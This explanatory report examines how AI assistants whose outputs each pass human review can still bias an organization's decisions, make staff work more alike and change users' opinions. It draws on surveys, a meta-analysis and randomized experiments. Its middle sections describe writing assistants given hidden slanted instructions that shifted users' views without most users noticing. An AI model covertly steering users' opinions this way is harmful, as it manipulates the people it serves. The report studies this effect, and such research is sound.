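# The combined effect of many individually reviewed AI assistants on an organization's judgment

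## How can outputs that each pass review change what an organization decides?

Many employees now do part of their work with an AI system that drafts a letter, summarizes a file or suggests a decision. Organizations commonly rely on a person to read each output before anyone acts on it. This review checks one output at a time, but an organization produces thousands, and its decisions as a whole can shift in some direction even when a competent reader would have approved every output. Evidence on this combined effect comes from several disciplines. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by authors at Stanford, Caltech and other universities, describes work on how people and AI interact as spread across computer science, economics, psychology and other fields, with different standards of evidence and limited exchange between them.

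Here, an *assistant* is an AI system, however capable, that drafts, summarizes or recommends for a person who then decides what to do with the result. *Now Entering* (Horwath, 2026), an essay on knowledge work, describes a copywriter at a software company who runs a set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. Some of the agents write newsletter drafts and email replies, which the copywriter reads and sends out. For those tasks, the agents are assistants. Another agent sends proposals to prospective clients by itself, so it is not acting as an assistant.

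*Per-output review* means that a person checks each draft or recommendation before using it. The check can be a ten-second glance or an hour spent comparing a summary with its source file. The copywriter's job is almost purely per-output review, since he says his executives expect him to manage the agents and check their work before anything goes out, and to do no writing himself.

*Organizational judgment* is what an organization records as true and what it decides across all its cases, rather than the opinion of its director or any one member of staff. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) summarizes a similar view, which organization theorists held long before language models existed, that an organization's knowledge is more than the sum of what its members know because some of it is in routines, documents and shared practices. The paper is about groups of AI agents working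 together, but the point also applies to employees who each have an assistant. Once an officer signs a case note that an assistant drafted, the note goes into the file, and the next officer to open the file has no reason to treat it as anything other than what the organization knows.

### How widely employees use assistants, and how often they check

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figures come from web surveys of a randomly recruited panel. Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries. While 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI tools, only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so.

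Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reported a separate poll in which three in ten workers used AI at work at least weekly, close to Gallup's figure. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Ipsos ran the poll in June with a probability sample of 1,533 people. Most of them were presumably working, since Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) describes the sample as employed or "marginally attached to the workforce."

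People's use of these systems fits the definition of an assistant fairly well. In the second quarter of 2026, 51% of employees who used AI used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 39% for general help or problem-solving, according to Gallup figures in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026). Fewer used it for coding or automation, at 16% each.

Use of generative AI varies even among people who do the same job. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". In a nationally representative US survey, they found generative AI in use across many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half of workers used it. So in a typical office, probably only some people work with an assistant.

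Figures on how often people check AI output are weaker, and they conflict. *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (Trade and Industry Development, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,012 employed US adults. In it, 40% said they review AI output every time before using it, 25% said most of the time, 17% said they look only when something seems off, and 18% said they usually trust the output as it is. These results deserve some caution. They come from Resume Now, which makes an AI résumé builder, and only 40% of the sample said they had used AI tools for work at all. Either many of the answers about checking came from people with nothing to check, or the percentages are based on far fewer than 1,012 people.

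Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) reports that 86% of 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries, all of them AI users, said they treat AI output as a starting point and not a final answer. Microsoft sells an AI assistant, and the question asks about an attitude more than a habit. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Someone could belong to both groups, generally treating drafts as a starting point but letting some through unexamined when busy.

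In July 2026, employed US adults reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and majorly reworking or mostly redoing just 5%, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a probability survey of 1,106 people. Much of the assistant's wording therefore survives into the finished work. The figure doesn't measure how carefully people check the outputs, because someone who reads a draft line by line and finds nothing wrong will also leave it alone.

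### One output and the whole set

Per-output review is meant to find faults in a single output that a reader can detect by checking it against the material behind it, such as a wrong date, an income figure copied from the wrong line, or a reference to a document that does not exist. Microsoft is referring to such faults when it warns that approving one bad output is manageable, but that the risk compounds when bad outputs get through at scale.

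A set of outputs has properties that no single output has, such as its average (for instance, the share of applications an office approves) and its variety, or how much the outputs differ from person to person. A coin that lands heads 53% of the time is biased, even though no single toss is wrong. To find the bias, someone has to look at many tosses and know what a fair coin would have done.

In a hypothetical office, 100 officers each decide 100 borderline applications a year. The rules permit either answer in these cases, so a competent officer could defend approving or refusing. Without AI assistance, the officers approve half of the 10,000 applications. The office then brings in an assistant that summarizes each application accurately, but in wording that slightly favors the applicant. Where an officer might have described a repayment record as "clean but short", the assistant writes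 "short but clean". The approval rate rises to 53%. Each officer now approves three more applications a year on average, and the office approves 300 more.

Every decision in this office is defensible. A supervisor who pulled any one of the 5,300 approved files would find accurate facts, a reasonable argument and the signature of someone who had read it. But the supervisor could not pick out the 300 extra approvals for a second look, because nobody can say whether the same officer would have refused a given application after reading a differently worded summary. The 300 is the difference between this year's total and the total the office would have reached on the same applications without the assistant, which it never learns. Last year's total of 5,000 is a rough substitute, but this year's applicants may simply be stronger. The change comes to a net one extra approval per officer every four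 months, and whether an officer could notice that is a separate question.

The shift is an improvement if the office had been too strict for years and was turning away people who would have repaid, but a problem if it had the balance about right or had money for only 5,000 approvals. Either way, nobody chose it. A director who wanted 300 more approvals a year would ordinarily have to announce a change of policy, and colleagues could object. In the invented office, the same change results from the phrasing of summaries that everyone agrees are accurate.

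The size of the effect depends on how many officers use the assistant. The estimate of 300 added approvals applies if all of them do. If 40 of 100 officers used it, which is closer to the pattern Bick and colleagues found, the same three-point lean among those 40 would add 120 approvals. Partial adoption would also create a new inequality between applicants, because their chances would depend slightly on whether their officer used the assistant.

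Evaluating an assistant draft by draft reveals little about any of this. *AI Behavioral Science* argues that researchers need to study human–AI interaction at the level of the individual, the organization and the wider ecosystem, and observes that designers tend to pursue goals in their own area and ignore spillovers into others. In the invented office, a vendor that tests whether summaries are accurate and whether officers like them could get excellent scores on both, but neither score would reflect the 300 approvals.

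### Three routes

The rise from 50% to 53% is a case of *shared bias*, an error in the same direction across many outputs. *Noise*, by contrast, is scatter among judgments of the same case, with no common direction. Some officers have always been strict and others lenient, and these leanings can cancel out across an office when they point in different directions. An assistant can give them a common direction because every officer reads summaries from the same model, running on the same instructions. The favorable wording is a bias relative to the office's old practice, but nobody knows the right approval rate, and the wording might have moved the office closer to it.

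A set of decisions can also change while its average stays the same. Suppose that two borderline files go to all hundred officers. Working alone, the officers split evenly on each, so the two files get 100 approvals between them. With the assistant, 90 officers approve the first file and 10 approve the second. The total is still 100, but the officers now disagree much less. This loss of variety between people is called *homogenization*, whatever happens to the quality of each piece of work. There is a good argument for it, since two people with the same file should get the same answer whichever officer handles it. But if the summaries undersell the second file's strengths, only ten officers are left who would see them, and the file will normally go to just one officer. Horwath extends the concern to competing firms, writing that when they all build on the same few models, it is almost as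 if they had all hired the same employee.

Changes in the reviewers themselves are harder to see because they happen outside the outputs. An *attitude shift* is a change in what a user believes after working with an assistant. An officer who spends a year reading summaries that give little weight to a short repayment record may come to think it deserves little weight. Experiments would have to establish whether people change their minds this way. If they do, the officer would carry the new view into cases where no assistant is involved, conversations with colleagues and the training of new staff. If the office then switched the assistant off, approvals might settle at, say, 5,200 instead of returning to 5,000. Review would also change, because a reviewer passes a borderline draft when it seems reasonable, and the reviewer's sense of what is reasonable would have moved toward the drafts.

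These routes can operate together, and an office would need a different measurement to detect each. It could detect the shared bias by counting approvals, if it had a sound baseline for comparison. Counting would not reveal the homogenization in the two-file case, because the total stays the same. The office would instead have to give the same file to several officers and see how often they disagree. To find out whether the officers' own views had changed, it would have to remove the assistant for some cases and compare the officers' decisions with those of colleagues who had never used it.

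## Does AI assistance make different people's work more alike?

On average, people who work with generative AI produce ideas, designs and texts that are slightly more alike than those of people who work without it. This finding comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 19 studies comparing the two groups.

### How researchers measure likeness

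Many of these studies use *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the usual score for two texts, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. Researchers average the score over all pairs of texts in a group, then compare the group that had AI with the group that did not. The comparison matters more than the score because any two texts on the same topic will score fairly high.

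Another method is to count distinct ideas. If ten people each propose five ways to improve a bus service, their combined list could contain 50 different ideas or only 12. Some studies instead ask experts to rate how much the ideas differ in meaning.

Measures of style show how widely writers differ in features such as word length and sentence structure, regardless of what their texts mean. In a lending office, one officer might write "the applicant has paid on time for eight months" and another might express the same content in a different style, as "eight months of payments, none late". Two other officers might use identical phrasing to give quite different reasons for a refusal.

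Many offices want their letters to sound alike and pay for templates to achieve this, but if their officers' reasons also become alike, fewer considerations get into the file. Embeddings mainly reflect content but also pick up some wording, so a rise in embedding similarity doesn't fully distinguish similar reasons from similar wording.

People's writing can even become more varied in style while becoming more alike in content. The Georgetown neuroscientist Adam Green and his team compared college application essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Organizations are misdiagnosing what’s killing their innovation* (Engelland, 2026) reports that the later essays used a more diverse vocabulary but their ideas were more alike. Someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the essays had become more varied.

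### The size of the effect, and where it is largest

The conference version of the meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of *d* = 0.334, meaning the average likeness score was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI than without it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

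The effect is statistically significant. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that it persisted when they varied the analysis, and that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, did not explain it. The 19 studies supplied 61 effect sizes. Because effects from the same study are not independent evidence, the researchers used a three-level model, which allows for such effects to resemble each other.

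How much AI made people's work more alike depended on the type of task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes four categories: divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people address a fairly specific problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It did not clearly differ among the other three categories, including divergent thinking, where people list uses for something like a paperclip and almost any answer will do.

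This is relevant to offices because most office work looks more like the transportation problem than the paperclip one. A manager who asks six analysts how to shorten a waiting list has already narrowed the range of sensible answers, and if all six ask an assistant, its most predictable suggestions will fit the question well. However, none of the four categories involves deciding cases, so applying these brainstorming results to loan approvals is an extrapolation.

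De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at studies outside the laboratory, of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. They found a small but significant loss of variety there too. Some of the similarity persisted in studies that gave people new tasks after they had stopped using AI. Both results rest on few studies, and the researchers call the second one preliminary.

### Stories and essays

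In one of the experiments that drew attention to the problem, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story, and the AI's ideas were three-sentence starting points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*. Independent evaluators rated the stories, and the researchers used text analysis to measure how similar the stories were.

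The AI ideas led evaluators to rate stories as more novel, particularly for writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test. But the stories from the AI groups were more like each other, with similar plot points and structures, even though the writers were free to ignore the suggestions and wrote the stories themselves. According to Engelland, the researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which a writer who has seen one idea tends to stay close to it.

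Padmakumar and He (2024) found a similar effect in argumentative essays. Their participants wrote alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback to follow instructions. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. Most of the effect came from the text the model contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. These results suggest that the effect depends on which model people use and how much of its text they keep.

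Using several models may help less than expected. In a study that Dolan also describes, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were. When the researchers made the models' output more random to increase variety, they got nonsensical sentences. So a firm that gives its sales team one vendor's assistant and its engineers another's may not get two different points of view.

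### Rewriting keeps the meaning and narrows the style

In those experiments the AI supplied ideas or new text. Employees also use assistants to polish text they have already written, and there the effect looks different. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) examined more than 880,000 texts across three studies.

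In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The researchers scored every text for writing complexity and measured the variance of the scores, or how widely they spread around their average.

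The variance usually fell, by 21–50% according to the paper's summary. The largest drop, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. But when Gemini rephrased the same stories, the drop was small enough to be due to chance, and when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the research abstracts, the variance rose by almost a quarter. The models are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current assistants.

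The rewrites changed meaning very little. In 87% of cases, the embedding similarity between the original text and its rewrite was above 0.95. Differences in content between authors therefore presumably survived. An employee who drafts a memo and then asks an AI assistant to polish it probably keeps more of their own content than one who asks it what the memo should argue. Both uses tend to appear as "writing" in figures on workplace use.

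Readers learn about people from how they write, so a uniform style loses some information even when the meaning survives. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' known traits, including age group, politics and personality, from their texts. On rewritten texts, the classifiers' accuracy scores fell by an average of about six points out of 100. For age group, the score fell from 35 to 26, close to the 24 expected from guessing. The researchers note that this could protect people from surveillance or discrimination. It could also remove signals that a clinician or a recruiter relies on.

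The classifiers' errors also followed a pattern. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often mistook Republican authors for Democrats and more often guessed that an author was older, male or less empathetic. In the terms used for the lending office, the rewriting homogenized the texts and also gave them a shared bias. An organization that reads customer letters for signs of distress could see calmer letters from customers who are no calmer than before.

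### The argument that reasoning narrows too

In an opinion paper, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that AI is also narrowing people's perspectives and ways of reasoning. They consider this a threat to collective intelligence, and cite research in which groups whose members approached problems in different ways outperformed groups of the most able individuals.

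Much of their evidence concerns the models. In one study, GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires on values and morals 1,000 times, at a setting meant to produce varied answers, but its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures. In tasks where a crowd's scattered guesses average out to roughly the right answer, the models gave nearly uniform, idealized answers. These results show that a model is a poor substitute for a varied group of people, but not that people reason more alike after using one.

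For its claims about how the model affects its users, the paper relies on studies of brainstorming and of writing with an assistant that favors one side of an issue. The brainstorming studies measure what people produce while using the AI, which may not reflect how they would reason without it. The paper lists the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question and notes a lack of studies that follow people over time. Sourati also suggests, in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that people who don't use AI will feel pressure to adopt the style of those who do. This is still conjecture, but if it is right, an assistant used by only some employees in an office would also influence the rest.

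The opinion paper acknowledges that too much variety makes coordination and communication harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect.

### Product proposals at Procter & Gamble

The test closest to ordinary corporate work took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 of the company's professionals, who spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their own business units. Some worked in research and development (R&D) and others in commercial roles such as marketing. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one person from each side, and with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Expert evaluators graded the proposals without knowing which had involved AI. Procter & Gamble has donated money to the Harvard institute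 behind the research.

| Who wrote the proposal | Average quality, in standard deviations above individuals without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

An individual with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Only pairs with AI were clearly more likely than individuals working alone to produce a proposal in the top 10%.

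The evaluators also rated how technical each proposal was, on a scale from one to seven. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and both groups produced a more balanced mix with no loss of quality.

This clearly benefits the firm in some ways. Senior executives had told the researchers that early ideas could be worse because of cultural divides between the two functions and the difficulty of getting both into one meeting. An R&D specialist who can produce a commercially sensible proposal alone can do so without waiting for that meeting.

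But the earlier differences between departments' proposals were also informative. Suppose the razor division asks both departments how to win back customers. Without AI, R&D proposes a new blade coating and marketing proposes cheaper refills, and the director learns that the departments disagree about why customers left. With AI, each sends a sensible plan that mentions both coating and refills. Each plan is better than the one its department would have written without AI, but the director may take their agreement as a sign that the diagnosis is right, when the plans agree because both departments asked the same model.

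Losing the difference between departments does not necessarily reduce total variety, since each department's proposals could now cover a wider range. However, an endnote in *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that the AI-assisted solutions were more similar to each other in their embeddings, so their content converged. The AI-assisted proposals were also more than twice as long, which may account for some of the similarity. The paper does say that AI preserved variance, but this refers to variance in quality: the gap between a participant's best and worst ideas was about the same with AI as without.

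Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's content in their final solution, though others kept none and used the assistant only to think through their ideas. If Padmakumar and He are right that work becomes more alike mainly because of the model's own text, the participants who kept the most of that text probably contributed most to the similarity.

### Was the work already uniform?

Engelland, who works at the research institute of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to professionals, thinks AI is being blamed for an older problem. College application essays followed a formula long before ChatGPT, because admissions committees rewarded it and consultants taught it, some for $5,000 or more. On this view, AI makes work converge faster on whatever an institution already rewards, and it gives poorer applicants the polish that richer ones used to buy. By the same reasoning, a company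 whose strategy memos all make the same points in the same order has been rewarding memos like that.

The objection has some support in the long-run data. Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance in writing complexity from 2018 onward in computer science abstracts, Reddit stories and local news articles from the site Patch. The abstracts were converging well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Engelland would predict this, because academic writing has strong conventions and reviewers who enforce them.

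After the release, however, the variance in the abstracts fell almost three times as fast as before. Reddit stories, which had shown no clear trend, began to converge. The variance in the Patch articles had been rising slightly, but it dropped sharply at the release and then declined gradually. A formula that institutions had rewarded for years does not explain why the trends in three such different kinds of writing changed at about the same time.

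The link to AI use is weaker than the timing suggests. The researchers used software to estimate how many texts were AI-written each month, and tested whether this share helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch, the only collection with a sudden drop. The Reddit result is also fragile because it depends on a model that uses the previous 20 months of data in a series of only 83 months. Changes in who was posting, or about what, could also have contributed.

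The randomized experiments answer the objection better. Doshi and Hauser's writers faced the same task and evaluators with or without AI, as did the staff at Procter & Gamble. Both groups had the same incentive to follow any formula the evaluators rewarded, yet the AI groups' work was more alike. Engelland accepts that AI causes a measurable shift. The objection still matters in practice, because if managers approve only memos that follow the expected pattern, taking away the assistant will not bring back much variety.

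### Does better individual work make up for the lost variety?

AI assistance can make different people's work more alike, but the effect depends on what the organization does with the work. If a firm collects ten independent proposals whose quality follows a bell curve and develops only the best one, that proposal will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An assistant that improves every proposal by 0.37 standard deviations, as at Procter & Gamble, raises this to 1.91.

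If the proposals also become more alike, the firm has the equivalent of fewer than ten independent proposals. The best of five independent proposals is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and adding the 0.37 gain from AI gives 1.53, about what the firm had without AI. So the firm comes out ahead unless similarity cuts its ten proposals to the equivalent of five or fewer, which would take a lot of duplication. The pooled effect of 0.334 on similarity can't be converted into a number of independent proposals.

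This assumes that the firm can recognize the best proposal. At Procter & Gamble, participants produced five ideas each and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random pick. People with AI still ended up with better ideas on average, because all their ideas were better to begin with.

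The larger share of top proposals from pairs with AI supports the same conclusion, but evaluators graded each proposal separately, so ten excellent versions of one idea would count as ten successes. This matters little to a firm that wants a single good product, but a firm that wants several different products, in case the market rejects the first, has fewer alternatives than the grades suggest. The same problem appears in Green's essays, where human judges rated the later essays as more creative although the range of ideas had narrowed.

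Variety doesn't help with some office work, such as answering questions about a refund deadline, but it matters when an organization asks for objections. When a hospital asks twenty department heads what could go wrong with a new admissions system, one reply that mentions the backup generators may be more useful than nineteen well-written ones about staff training. If all twenty heads use an assistant, every reply may be better written and organized, but perhaps no one will mention the generators.

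## Do writing assistants change what their users think?

After people write with a biased assistant, their opinions tend to be closer to the position its suggestions favor. Several randomized experiments have found this shift, but in most of them the researchers biased the assistant on purpose. There is much less evidence about the assistants that companies buy.

### Opinions after a short essay

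Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first large experiment on the question, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

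People who wrote with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This suggests that people were not just accepting text they didn't believe in order to finish sooner. The average opinion shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favorable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both small effects by the usual standards.

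Haste accounts for some of the slant in the posts. The slant was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a position may feel bound to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but without an earlier measurement, the researchers could not tell how far any individual's opinion had moved.

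Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2023 study, filled this gap with *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, meaning they fixed their plans in advance.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a writing tool that worked much like an ordinary word processor. As people typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept with the tab key. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. Another group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before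 writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

People who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its side than people who had written alone. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". An average shift of half a point would result if half the users moved one full step, for example from 3 to 4. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

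For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with GPT-4 suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When someone typed "In my view", the assistant might suggest continuing with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted toward its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not shift.

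About 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its words. They had in effect reviewed and rejected every suggestion, yet their opinions shifted too. These users chose to accept nothing, so they are not a random sample. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. If that was true here, the users who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's side than average, which would make a shift harder to detect.

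### Most users saw no bias, and warnings did not help

Roughly three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues had found the same pattern. In their study, only 10% of people noticed a slant when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed. Reviewers are therefore least likely to notice a bias they share, and in an office where most people lean the same way, most reviewers will tend to miss the same bias.

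In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people before the task that the assistant was biased and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

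Warnings did help in a different setting. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of views on economic policy that most academic economists reject. It was less persuasive when people had first read a warning about its political bias. Some people read that the model's training data favored the party they opposed, which gave them a reason to resist. The format may also matter, since someone in a debate knows that the other side is trying to persuade them, whereas a suggestion in a text editor appears in the middle of the user's sentence, as something they might have been about to say.

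### Why writing something might change a person's mind

Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations, all from older psychological research on how behavior affects attitudes. Suppose an officer in the lending office, prompted by an assistant, writes in a case note that the applicant's short repayment record is a minor concern.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having said one thing while believing another. On this explanation, the officer notices that the note conflicts with what she thinks, and she adjusts her stated opinion to match the note. In self-perception theory, which involves no discomfort, people partly work out their opinions by observing what they do, especially when they had no firm opinion before. The officer looks at her note and concludes that short records must not bother her much. In biased scanning, writing down reasons to discount a short record makes those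 reasons easier to recall, so they come to mind before the reasons for caution when someone later asks for her opinion.

The researchers found that people who write slanted text later report slanted opinions, which all three explanations predict. They varied the suggestions and measured opinions, but did not design the experiments to measure discomfort or to find out which arguments came to mind.

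Dissonance and self-perception could still explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions. Both require the person to have written something slanted, and these people could have done so in their own words. The weaker effect of the fixed list suggests that information alone does not explain the whole shift. But people read the list once, before writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so timing and repetition could also have made the difference.

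Assigning people a side to argue might help separate the explanations. Dissonance should then be weaker, because people could tell themselves they had no choice, but biased scanning should happen anyway. If biased scanning is the cause, asking the officer to list reasons for caution before she decides might counteract it, but this would do less against self-perception.

Jakesch and colleagues also found that the posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the assistant had simply persuaded people with good arguments, the researchers would have expected a gradual change over the course of a post.

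For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people, showing them replays of their own sessions with a biased writing assistant and asking what they had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they wanted to say, and they then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the topic. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Another rejected its cheerful suggestions about social media but wrote counterarguments to them, so the assistant still influenced what the essay was about.

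The writers nevertheless felt in control, because they could reject or edit anything. One denied being influenced, citing the suggestions he or she had rejected. But writers who can reject any suggestion still don't choose which ideas the assistant suggests.

Bhat and colleagues found the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 sessions. People with the favorable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text they had accepted directly. Users took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time judging the suggestions.

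This is a problem for per-output review because an officer who checks a finished draft is also deciding whether she agrees with it. If the draft leaves out a consideration, she has to think of it herself while her attention is on what the draft includes.

### Repeating an AI's errors without the AI

There is no correct opinion about the death penalty, so the essay experiments cannot show whether anyone's judgment got worse. Other experiments have used tasks with right answers and an AI that recommends answers instead of writing text.

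*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested people on a task of diagnosing a made-up disease. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample was diseased, based on which color was more common. A simulated AI labeled each image positive or negative. It was right about every mixture of colors except 40:60, which it always labeled wrongly. These samples were fairly easy to classify, since people working without the AI rarely got them wrong.

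In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, including ten of the misleading kind. Those who saw the AI's labels got an average of 2.2 of the ten wrong, compared with 0.7 for those working alone. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, tested whether the errors would continue once the AI was off. In the third, 197 people each worked both with and without the AI, and the order varied.

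| Experiment and group | Misleading samples misclassified, first phase | Misleading samples misclassified, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second: alone in both phases | 6% | 5% |
| Third: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the AI's error after they stopped working with the AI. In the second experiment, a little under half of the extra errors remained, and in the third, nearly all of them did. People who had worked with the AI also tended to classify new samples in the direction of its mistake when the samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no right answer. If the lending office's staff behaved like the people in the second experiment, switching off the assistant would remove just over half of the 300 extra approvals.

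Doing the task alone first did not protect people, although Vicente and Matute had expected that learning to do it properly would. People who had misclassified only 7% of the misleading samples by themselves misclassified 37% once the AI's labels appeared. Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough either, since 81% of the people in the third experiment said they had detected some.

Using an invented disease made the experiment easier to control, but it limits what the results show about experts. Participants had learned the rule only a few minutes earlier, and some may have taken the AI's labels as a hint that they had misunderstood it. A loan officer with ten years of experience has more knowledge to weigh against a bad recommendation. The phase without the AI also followed immediately, so the experiments do not show whether the error would have lasted until the next day.

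### Giving an answer before seeing the AI's

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants who began without the AI completed a whole set of cases before it was introduced. A stricter precaution is to have people commit to an answer on every case before they see the recommendation. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used this procedure in experiments with a total of 1,401 people.

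In one experiment, fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and the model chose "sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When a model cannot predict individual answers well, it can improve its score by favoring the more common one. An assistant trained on an organization's past decisions could amplify a slight bias in them in the same way.

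A new group of 50 people then did the task with this model. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change their minds. Before working with the model, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their initial answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these initial answers before seeing the model's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias from earlier trials rather than copying its answers.

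People did not drift significantly when the answers came from other people instead of the model. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but the stated source mattered too. People drifted less when told that the model's answers came from another person, and they did drift when told that other people's answers came from an AI.

Accurate AI, by contrast, improved people's own estimates in another task, where they judged what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage made their own estimates too high. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. An assistant that is right more often than an office's staff could therefore improve the staff's judgment, even on cases they handle alone.

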